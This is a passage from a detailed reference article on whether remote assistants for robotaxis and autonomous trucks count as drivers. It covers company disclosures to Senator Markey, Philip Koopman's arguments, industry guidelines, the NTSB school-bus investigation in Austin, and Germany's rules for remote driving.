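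Tesla's crash reports are less clear about who was driving. Tesla listed the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five, according to Motorhead, and in two it did not record a remote operator in the driver field. Motorhead says a person was driving remotely in every case. Tesla's description of the Houston crash, quoted by Electrek, is more ambiguous. Tesla said the ADS was "being supported remotely" when the car went onto the slope, and that the operator then "continued to recover the vehicle". At 2 mph, this could mean direct control or a series of nudges. Tesla marked that operator as remote, but an investigator would need Tesla's session logs to know whether the operator or the ADS chose the path.

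### Objections and replies

Aurora objects to putting the controls on the network at all, because an intruder might take them over. Tesla relies on encryption, authentication and a security process that it says meets ISO 21434, the international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity. Its speed cap would also limit what an attacker could do, provided the car itself enforces the cap. Tesla calls the maximum "enforced" but doesn't say whether the car does the enforcing. Even if it does, a car moving at 10 mph can injure a pedestrian, so Aurora's design is safer on this point, although some of its trucks will wait longer for help.

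Another objection is that the operator joins a trip that has already gone wrong and has to work out why from the camera feeds. Futurism, relaying reporting by Wired, lists network delay and an incomplete view of the scene among the risks. Starting from a standstill removes the time pressure, which is a good reply to the worry about delay. But in the July 2025 crash, the car was already stopped and the operator still drove it up a curb.

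Operators get less practice at remote driving as it becomes rarer. Someone who mainly answers requests for advice may go months without steering a car, and will then have to do it in the most awkward places. Tesla trains its operators in classrooms and behind the wheel, tests them on simulated cases and audits a sample of their sessions, but it doesn't mention a minimum amount of regular remote driving. Vay's drivers, by contrast, drive remotely every day.

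A company can deal with this in at least two ways. Waymo's tool is simple enough that agents don't have much skill to lose, though their first real use of it may be beside fast traffic. Kodiak gives the work to specialists who drive remotely for a living. This seems better for anything more complicated than creeping onto a shoulder, but Vay's drivers practise mostly in small cars, which handle differently from a truck with a trailer.

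Companies could also come to use remote driving routinely rather than as a last resort, because letting operators drive through a recurring problem may be cheaper than fixing the software that causes it. Markey called Tesla's refusal to say how often its staff take control "especially concerning", because they are allowed to drive the cars. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies keep these figures secret because they would show how limited the systems are.

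The Houston crash somewhat supports her suspicion. According to Electrek, Tesla had only three active cars there, and one needed this kind of rescue about a month after the service opened. One event is too few to establish a rate, and one would expect trouble in a new city. But Tesla's case depends on takeovers being "rare", and it could support that claim by publishing the number of takeovers per thousand trips, which would reveal very little about how its software works.

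## Whether giving advice amounts to driving

A Tesla operator who takes the controls is plainly driving. It is harder to classify a remote assistant who has no controls but whose answer can decide what the car does next. The advice-only companies say the ADS keeps full authority over the vehicle even when a person proposes the path. Critics say that person is doing part of the driving. Both sides can cite SAE's definitions, which include classifying objects in the driving task but treat someone who identifies an empty bag for the car as an assistant.

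### Koopman's argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has made the fullest case against the companies. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* responds to Mauricio Peña's February 2026 Senate testimony for Waymo and goes through Waymo's statements one at a time.

Waymo said the vehicle is always "in charge of" the driving task. Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. A surgeon, for example, can be in charge of an operation while a colleague does some of the cutting.

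Waymo also said its agents provide guidance and do not remotely drive. Koopman accepts that nobody in the Philippines is turning a steering wheel. But he says the statement leaves open whether an agent completes the driving task by supplying a missing piece of it, such as the colour of a traffic light. Reading traffic lights is part of driving, so a person who does it when the car can't has done that part of the driving.

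Peña called the agent's answer "just one additional input". Koopman points out that the same is true of an accelerator pedal, which for decades has been one of many inputs to the computer that sets wheel torque. Peña's phrase therefore proves little, but the two inputs do differ, since a driver presses the pedal continuously and the car normally responds, while an agent answers once and the ADS may not act on the answer.

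Koopman makes a more general argument in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, which divides the people around an automated vehicle into six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, incident responder, standby and maintainer. A supervisor has to notice danger and step in, while a decider only responds to requests from the automation, as most remote assistants do. Koopman argues that the automation would not need to send a request if its confidence were high enough to act without an answer. The decider's answer must therefore be able to change what the vehicle does, and the decider has a duty to take care.

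Waymo can reply that its cars ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, so a request doesn't prove that the car needed a person. But Koopman's argument still applies whenever the person's answer changes what the car does.

Koopman is less consistent about what to call these people. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he says that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion "probably should be called 'driving'" and that, in some sense, anyone whose input causes a crash is a driver. The second claim is too broad, because it would include a map supplier who caused a crash by recording the wrong speed limit. In the later article on roles, he says that "driver" or "non-driver" is the wrong question and argues only that deciders share responsibility for safety, which is easier to defend. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, he similarly treats accountability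 for crashes as more important than what the standards call the staff.

His suggestion that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help is weaker. SAE's levels allow a vehicle to change level during a trip, but at Level 2 a person has to supervise the driving the whole time. When an agent answers one question about a traffic light, the ADS, not the agent, is still watching for cyclists.

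In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also accuses the industry of calling its remote staff's work "assistance" to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. His argument about the driving task doesn't depend on that motive. Waymo had publicly described its agents' work in 2024.

### What Waymo has denied in writing

Koopman wrote in February that he knew of no written statement by Waymo that its remote assistants are not drivers. Less than two weeks later, Waymo came close to making one in its letter to Senator Markey. The company wrote that agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" and that nobody can start driving a vehicle remotely.

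The letter also makes a narrower statement, that Waymo has not used remote driving "where a human performs the Dynamic Driving Task". SAE's definition of remote driving includes performing only part of the task, so this statement doesn't rule out a person doing that. Waymo may not have intended to leave that possibility open. It could remove the doubt by saying that the ADS performs every part of the task during a session, including reading signals.

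A San Francisco case that Koopman describes suggests that giving advice can amount to driving. A remote assistant told a Waymo that a red light was green, the car entered the junction, and a mishap followed involving a crossing vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman asks what the assistant was doing, if not driving, since we would normally blame the person who decides to enter a junction against a red light.

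### Markey's back-seat operators

The title of the Markey report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, suggests a milder view, since a back-seat driver tells the person at the wheel what to do without touching the controls. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey accepts that assistants generally don't steer, brake or accelerate. It objects that they "command significant power" over the vehicles, and that the companies claim the cars are autonomous if they frequently need assistants' help.

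The office also wants assistants to hold American driving licences. Passengers who advise a driver don't need one, so the office evidently thinks the job is closer to driving than the title "assistant" implies.

The comparison to a back-seat driver is imperfect in other ways. Back-seat drivers speak up uninvited, whereas Waymo's agents wait for a request. A human driver who is told that a light is green can check, but a car that requests help with a light may already have tried and failed to determine its color.

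### The companies' reply

The companies first point out that the ADS starts the exchange by asking for help. A Waymo agent has no duty to watch the road for danger. The job therefore differs from a safety driver's, and Koopman himself makes this distinction in the roles he defines.

The companies also say the ADS has final control. In its letter, Nuro calls its system "the only driver and operator" of the vehicle in driverless mode and says the system will override assistants' inputs that could create a safety risk. On this view, an assistant who proposes a path is like a passenger who suggests a turn, because the driver still decides whether to take it. Whether the cars reliably reject bad suggestions is a separate question.

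Finally, Waymo says requests for assistance are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, because the ADS does the braking and evasive steering. This is convincing, since an agent who takes several seconds to answer couldn't prevent most collisions. But driving involves more than avoiding collisions, and a person who brakes perfectly but can't tell a red light from a green one still needs help with the rest.

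Some outside commentators defend the arrangement as good design. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, describes a construction zone where cones are out of line or have fallen over. The operator says the left lane is open, and the ADS checks whether it can see that lane clearly and whether anything is in it. If the advice doesn't match what it detects, the ADS can request advice again or stay where it is. Miller thinks a system that detects when it has reached the limits of its competence is better than one that freezes or guesses.

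The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* adds that Waymo cars have made mistakes around school buses that no human driver would have made, which suggests that no human is driving. The National Transportation Safety Board's later finding weakens this argument, because a person had supplied the wrong information in the case the Board investigated.

The reply shows that remote assistants aren't remote drivers in the ordinary sense and that the ADS controls how the car moves, but not that the ADS performs the whole driving task. Koopman is right that when a car can't read a signal and acts on a person's reading instead, the person has done part of the task.

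### The comparison with air traffic control

Miller says remote assistance resembles air traffic control more than remote driving, because the responders help the vehicle without steering it. The comparison is accurate on this point, since a controller can tell a pilot where to go while the pilot still flies the aircraft.

But controllers follow the aircraft in their airspace continuously and call pilots without waiting for a request. Waymo rejected the comparison with aircraft dispatchers for a similar reason. Pilots must also generally follow a controller's instructions, except in an emergency or when an onboard collision warning conflicts with them, whereas an ADS can reject an agent's suggestion. In both respects a controller has more authority than a Waymo agent, so the comparison understates Waymo's case.

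The comparison with air traffic control is too favorable to Waymo in one respect, because Waymo's agents come closer to sharing the driver's work than controllers do to sharing the pilot's. Controllers often know something the pilot can't see, such as the position of an aircraft in cloud. A Waymo agent works mainly from the car's own cameras and contributes a better interpretation of the same scene.

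Controllers also have a role in safety, since a wrong instruction can cause a collision. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that people who don't steer have no responsibility for safety. Miller doesn't claim that it does, and he says using staff in other countries makes accountability and oversight harder.

Aurora compares its specialists to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. But a dispatcher advises a person, who can read road signs and question the advice. SAE also treats dispatching as a separate job from remote assistance.

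### The 2023 best practice

Several companies rely on a guideline that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published on 28 November 2023. AVSC says that SAE International, Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced the group in April 2019. Waymo joined in January 2023, and AVSC announced Zoox as a member three weeks before publishing the guideline. Aurora, another member, says it led the effort to define remote assistance.

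AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the AVSC guideline for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. In remote assistance, the vehicle collects sensor data, an event triggers a request for help, and the remote assistant responds. The guideline distinguishes this from remote driving, dispatching, remote monitoring and customer support.

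In its main example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle isn't normally allowed to drive. The ADS requests confirmation before following them. The assistant looks at the sensor data and tells the ADS it may proceed, and the ADS drives around the works.

The most contested claim is that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT". This is a fair description of the job if it means that assistants have no duty to notice danger and intervene, but it is false if it means that a wrong answer can't affect safety. Suppose the temporary lines in the example are left over from earlier work and now lead into fresh concrete. An assistant who approves the route may send the car into it, unless the ADS recognises the concrete. Koopman notes that fresh concrete has already been a problem for two robotaxi companies.

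Koopman once told AutoVision News that the guideline was "both useful and timely" and that it left the vehicle with full responsibility for safe operation. By 2026, he was saying in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* that it needed a lot of work and that he strongly disagreed with any suggestion that assistants have no role in safety. The red-light and school-bus cases may explain the change.

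BSI's vocabulary, by contrast, describes remote assistance as supporting "trip continuation, safety and comfort". This seems about right, because it includes the job's effect on safety without calling the job driving.

The United Nations proposal published by GlobalAutoRegs cites the AVSC guideline and has the same difficulty. It describes an ADS that needs support for "tactical functions" while it continues to perform the entire driving task. SAE counts tactical functions, such as deciding whether to change lanes, as part of the driving task. Under that definition, the ADS performs the whole task while a person helps with some of it. The proposal calls this a developing area.

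AVSC's guidelines are voluntary, and all its members must agree before it publishes one, according to SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024). A small group with similar interests can write guidance quickly, and SAE can later draw on it for formal standards. But unanimity gives each company a veto over any requirement. A company that wanted remote assistants to count as drivers for some purposes would have needed every other member to agree.

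In August 2026, AVSC extended the guidance with a companion document on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants, and on the human factors that affect their performance. AVSC (2026) says the aim is partly to increase public trust. Attention to factors such as fatigue and distraction also suggests that the assistants' answers affect safety.

### What TÜV SÜD checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme over several months. Waymo calls the audit part of its safety strategy, so it presumably commissioned and paid for the work, though the announcement doesn't say so. Companies commonly pay for their own audits, and this doesn't make the result wrong, but it would have given Waymo a say in what TÜV SÜD examined and what the public would see.

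The auditors looked at how Waymo trains its agents and puts its policies into practice, and spent several days watching operations. They concluded that the programme followed the AVSC guideline. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the audit also covered cybersecurity and whether agents' activities met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving.

That last check is directly relevant to the dispute, but Waymo hasn't published the criteria. TÜV SÜD probably used the AVSC guideline, under which remote assistance cannot perform the driving task. If so, the audit could show that Waymo's practice matches the industry's definition, but not that the definition, which Koopman disputes, is right.

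Waymo published a summary quoting a TÜV SÜD director, who praised "procedural rigor and implementation evidence", but it didn't publish the audit report. The letter mentions a visit to "a Remote Assistance facility", and Waymo has four centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. An outsider can't tell which one the auditors visited, how many live sessions they watched, or whether they found any problems that Waymo then corrected. Waymo also doesn't say whether they examined the 2 mph tool or tested how often a car refuses bad advice.

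At the same time, Waymo announced a second TÜV SÜD audit, which covered how it builds and manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff. The audit is evidence of an orderly process, but it doesn't help decide whether an agent is driving.

### Four questions to ask of any remote input

A remote worker's job title doesn't establish whether they are advising or driving, so it helps to look at their individual inputs. The test below was devised for this reference, not taken from a standard or company. It is based on who starts the exchange, who chooses the path, who can refuse, and what happens if nobody answers.

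A person who can contact the vehicle without being asked may be expected to watch the road, which is a driver's job. A person who chooses the vehicle's path does some of the driving, because choosing a path is part of planning. A vehicle that can refuse advice has the final authority only if it can also check that advice. If the vehicle stays safe without an answer, the person is helping it finish the trip and isn't needed to prevent a crash.

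| Input | Who starts | Who chooses the path | Who can refuse | If nobody answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no confirmation of a manoeuvre | The ADS | The ADS proposes it and the person approves it | The ADS | The car waits, finds its own answer or makes a safe stop | Assistance |
| A drawn path | The ADS | The person draws the route; the ADS sets the timing and speed | The ADS, using its sensors | As above | Assistance, with shared planning |
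| A command to proceed through a disputed signal | The ADS | The ADS; the person decides whether the car may go | The ADS for obstacles, but perhaps not for the signal | The car presumably waits at the line | Borderline: the person does part of the driving task |
| Waymo's 2 mph tool | The agent prompts the movement; Waymo doesn't say whether the car must ask first | The tool fixes the steering angles; the agent decides when to move | Waymo doesn't say how its general rule on refusal applies | The car presumably stays in the lane until a crew arrives | Borderline, and closer to driving |
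| Vay's steering wheel | Vay, after a customer's order | The remote driver | Vay describes nothing on board that judges the driver's steering | The car doesn't set off, or it stops if the connection fails | Driving |

A person who wrongly confirms a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line, has contributed to whatever follows. But the car proposed the manoeuvre, and it can keep checking for oncoming traffic.

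Drawing a path gives the person more influence, because the ADS may never have considered that route. Koopman's division of roles supports this, since he treats a request as incident response, not a simple decision, once the question amounts to "what do I do now?" Even so, the ADS has to find a safe way to follow the path, and its sensors can detect most of the dangers along it.

An assistant's answer about the disputed signal can matter more than a carefully drawn path, even though the assistant may only have to pick a colour, because the vehicle has a much weaker check on it. An ADS that was unsure of the light has to rely on detecting cross traffic instead. A car that pulls away gently might take about four and a half seconds to cover 20 metres of junction. In that time, another car at 40 mph travels about 80 metres, and a parked truck could hide it at first.

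Under Shi and colleagues' test, this answer would count as assistance because it enters at the sensing stage. The test is useful for describing the software, but it doesn't cover whether the vehicle can check the answer.

Waymo's tool is borderline for a different reason. The agent has little control over the movement itself, but someone has to decide that a stopped car should start moving beside fast traffic. The agent is giving very specific advice if the ADS still monitors for obstacles and can reject the prompt, but is driving, even at low speed, if the ADS follows the prompt regardless.

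Nobody disputes the last row, including Vay. Butcher quotes a TÜV SÜD engineer who says that Vay's vehicle "can be fully remote-controlled".

### What companies would need to disclose

A company could list the kinds of questions about traffic signals that its remote assistants may answer and say which answers can replace the vehicle's own reading. It could then explain what else the vehicle checks before it moves. For example, if a Waymo enters a junction only after confirming that cross traffic has stopped, the assistant's reading of the light matters much less than the San Francisco case suggests.

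The number of such answers matters too. It would be useful for companies to report how many answers per million miles caused a car to do something it would not otherwise have done, counting signals separately from paths. They could also report how many answers were wrong and how many of those the cars rejected.

Much of the underlying data already exists. Waymo says it logs every interaction, and May Mobility records its assistants' proposals in the vehicle's log. Motional also answered Markey's question about crashes, though its answer was favourable and therefore easy to give. It said remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss.

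Waymo could briefly explain the 2 mph tool by saying whether an agent may use it without a request from the car, and whether the ADS brakes for a person or an object while the car creeps forward. Publishing the TÜV SÜD report, with any sensitive security details removed, would show whether the auditors asked the same questions.

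## Whether the vehicle refuses bad advice

If a car reliably rejects dangerous advice, it matters much less whether the person advising it counts as a driver. The advice-only companies all promise something like this, but their wording differs, and most qualify the promise.

### What the companies promise

In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo says the ADS "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe", which describes what the engineers intended. Later in the letter, it says the ADS can refuse any guidance "it deems unsafe", which leaves the decision to the software whose judgement is in question. Nuro also says its system is "designed to" override risky inputs.

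Aurora says its trucks would not accept an unsafe recommendation. It says elsewhere that a truck will act on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so, "to the full extent of its capability". Aurora is candid to include that qualifier, since a truck can't reject advice over a hazard it can't detect.

Zoox makes the strongest claim, saying that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", without qualifying this with "designed to". To reject such guidance every time, the robotaxi would need to read the scene correctly, and it may have contacted the tactician because it couldn't.

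The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But in its published letter, Tesla sets conditions for remote control without promising that the car will reject an operator's mistake. Tesla may have told the office more elsewhere.

Waymo's first sentence is narrower than it seems because it covers only path suggestions. Waymo explained in 2024 that agents mostly answer questions. The car will plan a path from an answer about which lane is closed, but the answer itself is not a path suggestion. The later sentence about "any guidance" covers answers too, but it applies only if the ADS recognises the danger.

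### What an onboard check can catch

The companies' examples concern physical hazards, such as a cyclist or an object in the suggested path. The ADS can compare the path with the current positions of everything its sensors detect and their likely positions over the next few seconds. These hazards are usually separate from the problem that prompted the request for help, so an ADS that needs help with some cones can still do this check well.

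Wrong answers about traffic rules are harder to catch because the road often looks clear. A check for obstacles would usually find none in a closed lane or on the road beside a school bus whose passengers haven't stepped out yet.

Cars have to stay still near a loading school bus so that nobody's safety depends on their braking. A car that broke this rule might still brake if somebody appeared, but that is a poor substitute for obeying it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The case apparently involved no school bus, but it shows that a car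 can react quickly and still hit a child.

### Why the check is weakest where it is needed

An ADS often requests help because its own reading of the situation is uncertain, and it then has only that reading to check the answer against.

Suppose agents answer questions about school buses correctly 99% of the time. If a car's software puts the chance that a bus has its signals on at 99% and the agent says they are off, the two pieces of evidence cancel out. That leaves a 50% chance that the signals are on, which is a very good reason to stay put. A car whose software starts at 50% is more likely to have needed help, but there the same answer lowers the chance to 1%, and the car will probably go.

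Real systems may not combine evidence this way. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and in those cases the car's check on the agent's advice should be stronger. But a car that accepted only answers matching its own assessment would gain nothing from remote agents and could stay stuck behind a parked bus.

A better design would account for how serious each mistake is. Waiting unnecessarily for a bus delays the trip by perhaps a minute, while passing one wrongly could kill a child. The software could require two agents to agree before it passes anything that resembles a loading school bus. Waymo doesn't mention such a rule in its letter.

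### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Public records describe one wrong answer in some detail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, is investigating it as case HWY26FH007. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that the agency may revise.

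At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no divider, and its speed limit is 35 mph. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo coming the other way in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The stopped Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

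The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation and remain stopped.

The software had correctly stopped the car, and waiting for the bus to leave would have been legal. The violation came after the agent answered, and whatever check the ADS made did not prevent it, although the bus's lights and stop arms were in front of the car in good weather. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent said no or why the car accepted the answer.

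The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's query. The NTSB's account gives the order of events but no causal link between them. If The Star is right, the passing cars may have made the software less certain of a correct reading. The agent may have seen the same cars and drawn the same wrong conclusion, in which case the two errors had a common cause.

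Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Both explanations seem unlikely. The agent worked in Michigan, whereas the office's complaint about licences concerns Waymo's staff overseas, and the question put to the agent was about lights rather than Texas law. Waymo's usual delay of a fraction of a second couldn't have hidden signals that stayed on while several cars drove past, though a serious fault in the video might have. The office's more important question is why the car followed the advice.

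### An earlier defect with a different cause

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses in Austin since the autumn, but the company traced many of those cases to a software fault that did not involve agents. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that stops them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

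Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all the affected vehicles so that staying still for a bus took priority over getting out of its way. In December, with the repair already in place, it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

The January case therefore looks like a different failure. The car stayed still until a person told it that the signals were off. The software repair had fixed one fault but left another way for a car to make the same illegal move.

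Waymo wrote in its recall report that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions "remained fully functional" while its cars passed stopped buses. So a car can break a traffic law even when the part of the system that would reject an occupied path is working normally.

### Waymo's response and the later investigations

When the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, Waymo's Mauricio Peña said there had been no collisions. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he said Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week, and he was confident that their performance around the buses was "superior to human drivers".

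Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Peña noted that Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Peña's reply addresses Waymo's overall record but doesn't explain why the onboard check failed to stop the car.

Waymo wrote to Markey five weeks after the Austin case and didn't mention it. Markey had asked about any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, and Waymo withheld that information as confidential. Waymo may not have counted a pass without a collision as a near miss. But it assured him that the car could refuse unsafe guidance, although one of its cars had recently acted on a wrong answer.

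*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the Austin school district had already met in December to review data collection on different bus light patterns. The district had also asked Waymo to stop operating while students were using its buses, and Waymo refused. By late January the district had counted 23 illegal passes, according to Blad. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) reports that the NTSB later added a pass on 25 March to its investigation.

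On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software repair had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In January, CBS News had reported that at least four of about two dozen incidents in Austin happened after the update. Either there have been many more since then, or NHTSA is counting different cases.

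Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but few school buses run during the summer holiday, which was part of that period. Some illegal passes also don't lead to citations, including the first one in the recall report, on 22 September 2025.

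NHTSA says it will determine what caused the incidents after the repair. If wrong answers from agents preceded many of them, remote assistance is a serious weak point. If the January case was the only one, Waymo could reasonably call it a rare mistake, though its check should have caught it.

### How accepted errors add up

One case can't show how often cars act on bad advice. That rate equals the rate of bad advice multiplied by the share of it that the cars accept.

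A hypothetical fleet receives 10,000 answers a day, of which 50 (0.5%) are wrong. Engineers give the cars deliberately wrong answers in a representative sample of scenes, and the cars accept 10% of these answers. The engineers would then expect the fleet to make 50 × 0.10 = 5 bad moves a day.

This estimate assumes that assistants are equally likely to be wrong in every scene. But suppose a tenth of the scenes are hard, perhaps because of low sun or a truck that hides half the signal, and the cars accept 5% of wrong answers in clear scenes and 55% in hard ones. The average over the whole sample is still 10%. The assistants look through the same cameras, so they too make most of their mistakes in the hard scenes.

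| Scenes | Answers a day | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers accepted | Bad moves a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 40 | 55% | 22 |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 45% | 22.5 |

In this example, the fleet makes four and a half times as many bad moves as the engineers expected, although they measured both averages correctly. Halving the share of bad advice that the vehicles accept in hard scenes would prevent 11 bad moves a day, while halving it in clear scenes would prevent one every four days.

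Correlation can also reduce the number of bad moves. If all 50 mistakes came from tired assistants in clear scenes, the cars would make only 2.5 bad moves a day. The Austin case isn't reassuring, because the car accepted the wrong answer even on a dry street in daylight.

The number of bad moves measures how well the onboard check works, but it isn't a crash rate. Most bad moves wouldn't hurt anyone, since the road may be empty or the car may brake in time.

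### Tests that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be how often a car refuses deliberately wrong answers. Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events, so engineers could replay those recordings in simulation, replace the correct answers with wrong ones, and count how often the ADS acts on them.

The results would need to separate physical hazards from traffic rules. For example, a system that refused all of 900 suggestions to drive into an obstacle, but only 50 of 100 wrong answers about signals, would have an overall refusal rate of 95% despite accepting half of the wrong answers about signals. The results should also show how uncertain the ADS was before it received each answer, because it is in doubt whether the ADS refuses bad advice when its uncertainty is high.

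The test would need a few hundred trials of each kind. If a car accepted none of 300 wrong answers about school buses, its true acceptance rate for similar scenes would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. An outside laboratory should choose the scenes, because a company could otherwise tune its software to pass.

Waymo says it validates that its vehicles refuse unsafe paths in every software release, so it must already have results. It could publish them and say whether the tests include wrong answers to factual questions like the one in Austin. It also scores its agents on correctness, so it should be able to estimate how often they are wrong.

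The NTSB's final report may answer the narrower question of what went wrong on East Oltorf Street, including what the agent saw and how the ADS used the agent's answer. CBS News expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says it could take up to 24. The NTSB can't order Waymo to change anything, but Lung and Carlson note that companies typically adopt its recommendations.

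## Who is the driver in law

A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when police enforce traffic rules, whether or not anyone is on board. Waymo was therefore the natural party to ticket when one of its cars in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent's wrong answer. Other places divide responsibility differently, and Germany's division is the most detailed because it regulates remote drivers and remote assistants separately.

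### Germany's remote driver and technical supervisor

The rules for remote driving are in the StVFernLV, a German federal regulation whose full title is *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). It applies from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. A remote driver is the driver in law for as long as they are controlling the car or are supposed to be, so someone who looks away at a phone is still the driver. It is less clear whether they remain the driver after the connection is lost, since nobody can be expected to steer a car they can't control.

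Vehicles that drive themselves come under a different law, which took effect on 28 July 2021. An ordinance completed it a year later, according to *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024), the transport ministry's draft of the remote-driving rules. The 2021 law added the role of technical supervisor to Germany's Road Traffic Act, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). The technical supervisor is a person who can switch off the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

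The supervisor's work resembles remote assistance. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it wouldn't endanger traffic. In some situations the supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out by itself.

The Act requires the vehicle to check a manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and to stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger people. Waymo and Zoox promise something similar in their letters to Senator Markey, but Germany makes this a condition of approval. The wording covers danger to people, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a car from following advice that breaks a traffic rule on an empty road.

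| | Remote driver | Technical supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Role in law | The driver | Not the driver |
| Qualifications | At least 21; a licence for the vehicle class for three unbroken years; training by the keeper; the fitness standard for carrying passengers | Under the 2022 ordinance, a technical qualification, training and a driving licence |
| Vehicles at once | One | The Act sets no such limit |
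| Approval | A federal permit for the car and local approval of the area | A federal permit for the vehicle and local approval of the area |
| Civil liability | Presumed at fault, but may prove otherwise | Liable only if the claimant proves fault |
| Insurance | The keeper's policy must cover the remote driver | The keeper's policy must cover the supervisor |

The keeper (*Halter*) is whoever runs the vehicle on their own account. For a robotaxi or a short-term rental, this is normally the company. The keeper is liable for damage the vehicle causes in operation even if nobody was at fault, with a narrow exception for force majeure. Whether an employee counts as a driver or a supervisor therefore matters a lot to the employee, but much less to somebody whose car has been hit.

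The keeper must also employ the remote driver. This could be awkward for a company that wants to supply remote drivers to other fleets, as Vay does for Kodiak in Texas, because the fleet's owner would have to employ them itself. The driver and the driving station must be in Germany, so the new rules don't allow Vay to drive cars in Berlin from Barcelona, as it has done. Exemptions under older vehicle rules remain available until the end of 2026.

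The regulation sets a figure for delay, which Vay's public account of its own system does not. It adds the time from camera to screen to the time from the driver's controls to the car's steering and brakes. Up to a total of 0.2 seconds, no special measures apply. Above that, the station must warn the driver and display a lower maximum speed, and the driver has to slow down to it safely. The new speed keeps the distance the car travels during the delay the same as it would have been at 0.2 seconds:

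new maximum speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h. At 40 km/h, which is about Vay's limit in Las Vegas, a delay of 0.3 seconds would lower the maximum to about 27 km/h. The station must also show the stopping distance, including the distance the car covers during the delay.

A company needs two approvals before it starts. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the car and its remote driving equipment, and a state authority approves the area. The state authority can require a safety driver for a period, or prohibit passengers or freight. The keeper must also fund independent research on how remote driving affects traffic and the drivers, with a final report after 36 months. These are heavy demands for a small company, but they should eventually produce the kind of evidence that Vay's American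 service has not produced.

### Great Britain's two separate tracks

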